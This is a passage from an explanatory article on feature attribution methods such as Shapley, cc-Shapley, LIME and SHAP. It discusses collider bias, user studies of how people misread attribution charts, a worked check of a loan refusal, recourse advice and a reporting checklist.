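| Probability of diabetes minus the average of 15 | +82.0 | −14.8 |
| Shapley value of carbohydrates | +39.6 | −8.8 |
| Shapley value of glucose | +42.4 | −6.0 |
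| cc-Shapley value of carbohydrates | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley value of glucose | +42.4 | −6.0 |
| do-Shapley value of either feature | 0 | 0 |

The cc-Shapley values don't add up to the top row, so they can't provide a complete breakdown of the 82 points. Martin and Haufe accept this as a consequence of treating the scored feature and its context differently.

### Scoring one feature at a time

A simpler way to avoid collider bias is to ignore the context and score each feature by E[Y | X(j)] − E[Y]. Haufe and others proposed remedies of this kind earlier. In the example, carbohydrates again score zero.

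But the patient with the small breakfast then gets a glucose score of only 2.7 points (17.7 − 15), although his reading is alarming once the doctor knows how little he ate. His cc-Shapley value for glucose is 42.4 because it takes the small breakfast into account.

Scoring features separately can also miss interactions completely. Suppose the outcome is the product of two independent features, each −1 or +1 with equal probability. As with the XOR function, knowing one feature leaves the expected outcome unchanged, so each feature alone scores zero. At (1, 1), both the Shapley and the cc-Shapley values are 1/2 for each feature. Martin and Haufe use features that are 0 or 1 instead and state that each alone scores zero. That is a mistake, because the outcome then averages 1/2 when X1 is 1 and 0 when X1 is 0, so X1 alone scores +1/4 or −1/4.

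### Tests of cc-Shapley values

Martin and Haufe generated 3,000 random linear systems with eight features. Rather than compute full cc-Shapley values, they estimated the coefficient of one feature, X1, in three ways: on its own, with a second feature X2 observed, and with X2 set by intervention. In systems where X2 acted mainly as a collider, observing X2 usually moved the coefficient of X1 far from its value on its own, but intervening on X2 left it unchanged. The theory predicts this, but it is more informative that the result held when an algorithm called DirectLiNGAM learned the causal graphs from the data. DirectLiNGAM works for linear systems that have no hidden confounders and whose noise isn't normally distributed, and the researchers had built the systems that way.

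Martin and Haufe's second test simulates diagnosing diabetes from body mass index, blood glucose and average blood sugar. A higher body mass index raises the risk of diabetes, which is 12 per cent at an index of 25 and 27 per cent at 35. The index's ordinary Shapley values have the opposite sign, so a high index counts against diabetes. This happens because body mass and diabetes both raise the two sugar measurements, so a high index partly explains a high reading, as breakfast did in the earlier example. The cc-Shapley values have the right sign. Nothing in this graph causes body mass, so its cc-Shapley value equals its total effect on the risk. Martin and Haufe wrote the equations by hand, and the example shows that a sign can flip but not that this is common.

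The third test used Sachs and colleagues' 2005 measurements of proteins that signal to one another inside cells, with the level of the protein PKA as the target. Martin and Haufe fitted a causal model to the data, using a published graph, and computed the scores on data simulated from that model. Considered alone, a high level of the protein PKC was associated with slightly more PKA. PKC's Shapley values were mixed or even negative, while its cc-Shapley values kept the slight positive association. For another protein, Jnk, all the methods broadly agreed.

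The graph contains several colliders between PKC and PKA, so collider bias could plausibly explain the difference. But nobody knows the correct scores for these proteins, and agreement with one-at-a-time scores is weak evidence because those scores can miss interactions. An error in the published graph would also affect both the simulated data and the cc-Shapley values.

### Relevance without an effect

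Glucose gets a cc-Shapley value of 42.4 points for the patient with the small breakfast, although it has no effect on whether he has diabetes, so a drug that lowered his reading would leave him diabetic. The method credits effects of the outcome because it observes those features instead of setting them. Computing do-Shapley values means setting every feature, so glucose and breakfast both get zero. Both also get zero under intrinsic causal contributions.

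The doctor and the bank therefore need different scores. The doctor wants to know which findings point to diabetes, so scores of zero for every test result would be useless to her. The managers want to know what would happen if they changed late payments, and cc-Shapley values can mislead them because the method removes collider bias but not confounding. In the version of their example in which late payments are harmless, Y = 2Z, a customer with x = 3 gets a cc-Shapley value of 1.5 for late payments, even if the bank has recorded job insecurity. This value is the average of the term without context, which is 3 because late payments carry information about people's jobs, and the term with job insecurity fixed, which is 0.

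Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values still give a large breakfast a negative contribution to predicted diabetes, because they explain a model that uses breakfast size. Asymmetric Shapley values avoid this problem when they are redefined to explain the outcome instead of the prediction, but they can give zero to an informative symptom when another symptom lies causally between it and the disease.

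### What these methods require

Do-Shapley values, intrinsic contributions and cc-Shapley values all require a causal graph that includes the outcome, and a wrong arrow changes the scores without any warning in the output. Do-Shapley values can still be computed with some hidden confounders, as long as the effects remain identifiable. Martin and Haufe assume no hidden confounders and call the related assumption of uncorrelated noise "typically an oversimplification".

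The computation also grows quickly with the number of features. Calculating cc-Shapley values exactly requires fitting two models for each feature in each possible context, which comes to 2,048 models for eight features and about 21 million for 20. Martin and Haufe suggest that the faster methods for do-Shapley values might help, but they haven't tried them.

A causal graph also requires each variable to mean the same thing in every row of the data. Late payments meet this requirement, but a pixel at a given position may show an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next, so no single set of arrows can describe its causes. To apply these methods to images, researchers would first have to extract variables with a stable meaning, such as the presence or size of a tumour, and then draw the graph for those.

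## What should be checked before acting on an attribution?

Few people who act on a feature attribution have a causal graph. They look at a chart of LIME or SHAP scores and decide whether to deploy a model, contest a refusal or change how they manage their money. Several studies have recorded how data scientists and members of the public use these scores and what mistakes they make.

### When two methods disagree

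For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. Nearly all ignored differences in the size of the scores, because LIME and SHAP measure different things. Most cared whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same signs.

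The researchers then applied LIME, KernelSHAP and four slope-based methods to models trained on four datasets. On photographs, the rankings from LIME and KernelSHAP had a correlation of 0.90. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words in the same position. That measure is strict, since the lists A, B, C, D and D, A, B, C have the same features but no matching positions. Still, for a neural network with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced partly reversed rankings for some people.

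Some of this disagreement involves no error. The loan applicant's income gets a SHAP score of −5 because it is below average, while LIME with its bins switched off would give income a positive coefficient because more of it helps. Both are right. Sarpong and Commey therefore suggest checking three things before calling a disagreement real:

1. Do both methods explain the same output, using the same features?
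2. Do they use the same value function and baseline?
3. How far is each from its own result with a much larger sample?

Practitioners rarely seem to make such checks. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them academics, pairs of explanations of the same prediction and asked which they would rely on. The most common reasons for their choices were the theory behind a method or how recent it was (33 per cent), a match with intuition (32 per cent) and a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23 per cent). Fourteen participants had encountered conflicting explanations at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb to resolve the conflict, five had no way to resolve it, and two measured how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper reports that 86 per cent had no principled method, which means 12 of these 14 people.

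Choosing an explanation by intuition is the most worrying of these habits, because an engineer who keeps whichever one looks sensible will throw away the one that shows a fault.

### What people read into a chart

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists examine an income model with either SHAP or the plots of an additive model. The researchers had built six common problems into the data and the questions. For example, they had changed the recorded age to 38 for a tenth of the high earners, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another confirmed SHAP's result with a statistical test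 on the same corrupted data.

Kaur and colleagues surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but rated it no less ready for deployment. Only 18 per cent of all participants gave low ratings for readiness. People read the additive model's plots more accurately than SHAP's, which is a practical reason to use additive models where they predict well enough.

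In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine members of the public a SHAP chart for someone who wanted a higher credit limit. All nine correctly read which features had raised or lowered his score, but four also used the chart to judge what would happen if a feature increased, which it doesn't show. One reasoned that three features had contributed negatively, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". Showing the participants two other kinds of explanation alongside the SHAP chart did not reliably correct such errors.

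In a follow-up with 316 people online, 54 saw only the SHAP chart and a short note about it. They answered 68 per cent of questions correctly when the chart contained the answer. When it didn't, and the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation", they were correct about 37 per cent of the time, going by the published totals. Some may have been reluctant to choose that response in a quiz.

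Another group first used a chatbot that told them when a question couldn't be answered from the chart and then gave them an explanation that did answer it. In the test, without the chatbot, they answered 80 per cent of the first kind of question correctly and about 73 per cent of the second. So people can learn a chart's limits quickly, at least for the misreadings the chatbot was designed to correct. Nobody tested whether they still remembered those limits a week later.

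Other evidence is similarly mixed. *CoAX* (2026) tested how well 335 people could predict a model's decisions, with or without explanations, and excluded another 165 who failed a simple comprehension check after a tutorial. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), experts considered what European data-protection law requires of explanations. Some found a SHAP chart uninformative or potentially misleading, but others thought it could help a customer contest a decision by showing where to inquire further. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) notes that user studies are still less common than automated tests and give mixed evidence on whether explanations help.

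### Checking one loan refusal

Suppose the loan applicant complains that her late payments caused the refusal, and an analyst at the bank has to reply. The model predicts a 62 per cent chance that she will repay, and the bank lends at 79 per cent or above. Late payments have the largest score, −12. The model is linear, to keep the arithmetic simple, but the analyst doesn't know this. It subtracts 4 points for each late payment and adds 1 point for every $250 of savings and 1 for every year at the current address.

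1. *Name the claim.* "Late payments caused the refusal" is too vague to test. A testable version states what changes, what stays fixed and what should follow: "With the late-payments entry at 0 and every other entry unchanged, the model would have approved her."

2. *Choose the value function.* This claim concerns the entries in her row, so the analyst needs marginal scores. If the software uses TreeSHAP, she should check which version.

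3. *State the baseline.* The applicant has spent six years at her address and the average applicant three, which gives that feature a score of +3. If approved customers average seven years and the analyst compares her with them, the score becomes −1. Another year at the address would add 1 point in either case.

4. *Measure how realistic the samples are.* The analyst can count how many altered rows resemble some real applicant on every feature, as Mase and colleagues did, and run the same count on held-out real rows. If far fewer altered rows pass, she should recalculate the scores without the ones that failed. A large change would be a warning that the original scores depend on the model's behaviour where it had little data.

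5. *Repeat the run, and retrain the model if the claim goes beyond it.* New random seeds and new background rows show how much of a score is noise, which matters especially for LIME. The complaint concerns the one model that refused the applicant, so retraining is unnecessary here. It becomes necessary if the bank wants to say which features predict repayment in general, because equally accurate models can rank features differently.

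6. *Test the conclusion.* The analyst enters 3, 2, 1 and 0 late payments, and the model returns 66, 70, 74 and 78 per cent.

None of these predictions reaches 79, so the claim in step 1 is false. Late payments lowered her prediction and have the largest score, but the model would still have refused her if she had no late payments and everything else were unchanged. With no late payments and another $250 in savings, it would have approved her.

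A claim about whether she would actually repay needs a causal study instead, such as the randomized trial of reminders.

### Four uses, four tests

| Use | What the user needs to know | Scores to start with | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Debugging | How the output responds to each input | Marginal | Query changed inputs, then inspect the data |
| Auditing for discrimination | Whether decisions depend on a protected trait, directly or through proxies | Marginal and conditional | Change the trait's entry in real rows, and compare decisions across groups |
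| Advising a person | How the prediction would change if she acted | Causal | Query the row she would have after acting |
| Scientific discovery | What affects the real outcome | Do-Shapley values, or any scores as a source of hypotheses | An experiment or another causal study |

Debugging may require checking the data even when the attribution is correct. SHAP correctly showed the spike at age 38, and querying the model at 37, 38 and 39 would have confirmed it. But the model had accurately learned from bad data, so only someone who looked at the ages in the data would have found the fault.

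An auditor has to allow for the possibility that the bank designed its model to pass the audit. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who showed that a model can discriminate against real people and still get harmless-looking explanations from LIME and KernelSHAP, because it behaves differently on the unrealistic rows that these methods query. The realism check in step 4 also helps to assess this risk, since if the auditor can easily tell altered rows from real ones, the bank's model could too. The auditor can avoid the problem by comparing the model's decisions about real men and women, though a gap in approval rates doesn't by itself show which feature produced it.

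Martin and Haufe point out that, in scientific discovery, a feature with a negative score may lower the outcome or, like breakfast in their diabetes example, have no effect on it. A researcher needs outside knowledge of how the features arise to tell which is the case.

### Advice that allows for side effects

The applicant will probably want to know what she could have done differently. Researchers call an action that would reverse an automated decision *recourse*. The queries in step 6 returned 78 per cent when her record showed no late payments, which suggests that paying on time wouldn't have been enough.

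But suppose her late payments cost her $500 in fees and interest. If she had paid on time and kept the money, her savings would have been $500 higher, adding 2 points. The model would have predicted 80 per cent and approved her.

Side effects can also make advice that looks sound do more harm than good. Her savings have a score of −4, so an adviser might suggest moving to a cheaper flat. If that saved her $1,000, it would add 4 points, but it would also reset her years at the address from six to zero, which would subtract 6 and bring her prediction down to 60 overall.

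Karimi and colleagues argue that recourse should recommend actions rather than new feature values. To do this, an adviser uses a causal graph to work out how an action would change the person's other features, then queries the model on the resulting feature values. Martin and Haufe say this line of work aims to produce altered cases that are coherent with the actual world.

The result is only as reliable as the causal knowledge behind it. If the applicant would have spent the $500 instead of saving it, her prediction would have stayed at 78 and the bank would have refused her. An adviser who isn't sure should recommend a change that clears the threshold by a comfortable margin, especially since the bank may have replaced the model by the time she applies again.

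Advice can also improve a prediction without improving the outcome. Borrowing $1,000 from a relative on the day of the application would raise her recorded savings and add 4 points, but it would hardly make her more likely to repay.

### A reporting checklist

Sarpong and Commey propose ten items that any study using feature attributions should report. They illustrate the list with a made-up credit-risk model:

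| Item | What to report | In the credit-risk example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R1 | The model and the output explained | Boosted trees; probability of default for one record |
| R2 | What counts as a feature, and how the scores are displayed | 14 columns of a table |
| R3 | The baseline | 1,000 rows of training data |
| R4 | The value function, or how the method alters inputs | Marginal |
| R5 | The sampling design | Exact TreeSHAP calculation |
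| R6 | Which axioms hold | Shapley's four, and three others |
| R7 | Approximation error, sample sizes and seeds | No sampling error |
| R8 | A sanity check | Scores change when the model's parameters are randomized |
| R9 | A measure of faithfulness and one of stability | Infidelity of 0.012 |
| R10 | Known failure modes that may apply | Income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71 |

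*Infidelity* in R9 is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the actual change when the input is perturbed.

The list would help readers a good deal, since reporting items R3 and R4 alone would resolve many apparent disagreements between methods. But a completed list can easily look more thorough than it is, as the example shows. It gives no measure of stability, although R9 requires one. Its claim of no sampling error applies to TreeSHAP's calculation but not to the choice of 1,000 background rows, which are a sample.

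A more serious gap is that the list has no item on which causal claim the scores are meant to support. Sarpong and Commey do warn against causal misreadings. They say that published papers have treated a score as the change in the prediction per unit of the feature, and as a measure of the feature's importance for the underlying phenomenon. An author could mention this danger under R10, but readers can't learn from a general warning which conclusion the author is drawing. The list also has no item on whether the scores stay similar when the model is retrained. R7 covers the seeds of the explanation method, and Sarpong and Commey leave uncertainty from training as an open problem.

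The bank's analyst could complete all ten items and still wrongly tell the applicant that a clean payment record alone would have got her the loan. Adding two more lines, one for the claim from step 1 and one for the result of the test in step 6, would prevent this.

### Does the field need a definition of a correct explanation?

Haufe and colleagues, and Freiesleben and König, think better reporting is not enough and have called for formal definitions of a correct explanation. Researchers could then prove that a method meets the definition, or test the method on data where they know the right answer. Without a definition, they can show that two methods disagree but not which is wrong.

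One proposed requirement is that a method give importance only to features statistically associated with the outcome. Martin and Haufe consider this necessary for both scientific discovery and debugging. Conditional Shapley values fail the requirement in the breakfast example, where carbohydrates are unrelated to diabetes but still get a score.

It makes sense for a scientist looking for risk factors, but I doubt it suits debugging. The best model in that example uses breakfast size, so if a nurse mistyped the patient's carbohydrate intake, the predicted probability of diabetes would change. An engineer who saw a score of zero for that column would have no reason to check it.

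Others accept attributions for limited purposes. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) takes no position on the value of explanation methods and treats their results as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model. Sarpong and Commey argue that an attribution's meaning depends on its stated assumptions.

These positions are more similar than they seem, because the breakfast example suggests that correctness has to be defined separately for each question. But stating the question doesn't guarantee that a score is the right answer to it. If the applicant asks how far her prediction would rise with no late payments, her SHAP score would still suggest 12 points, when the model's prediction would rise by 16.
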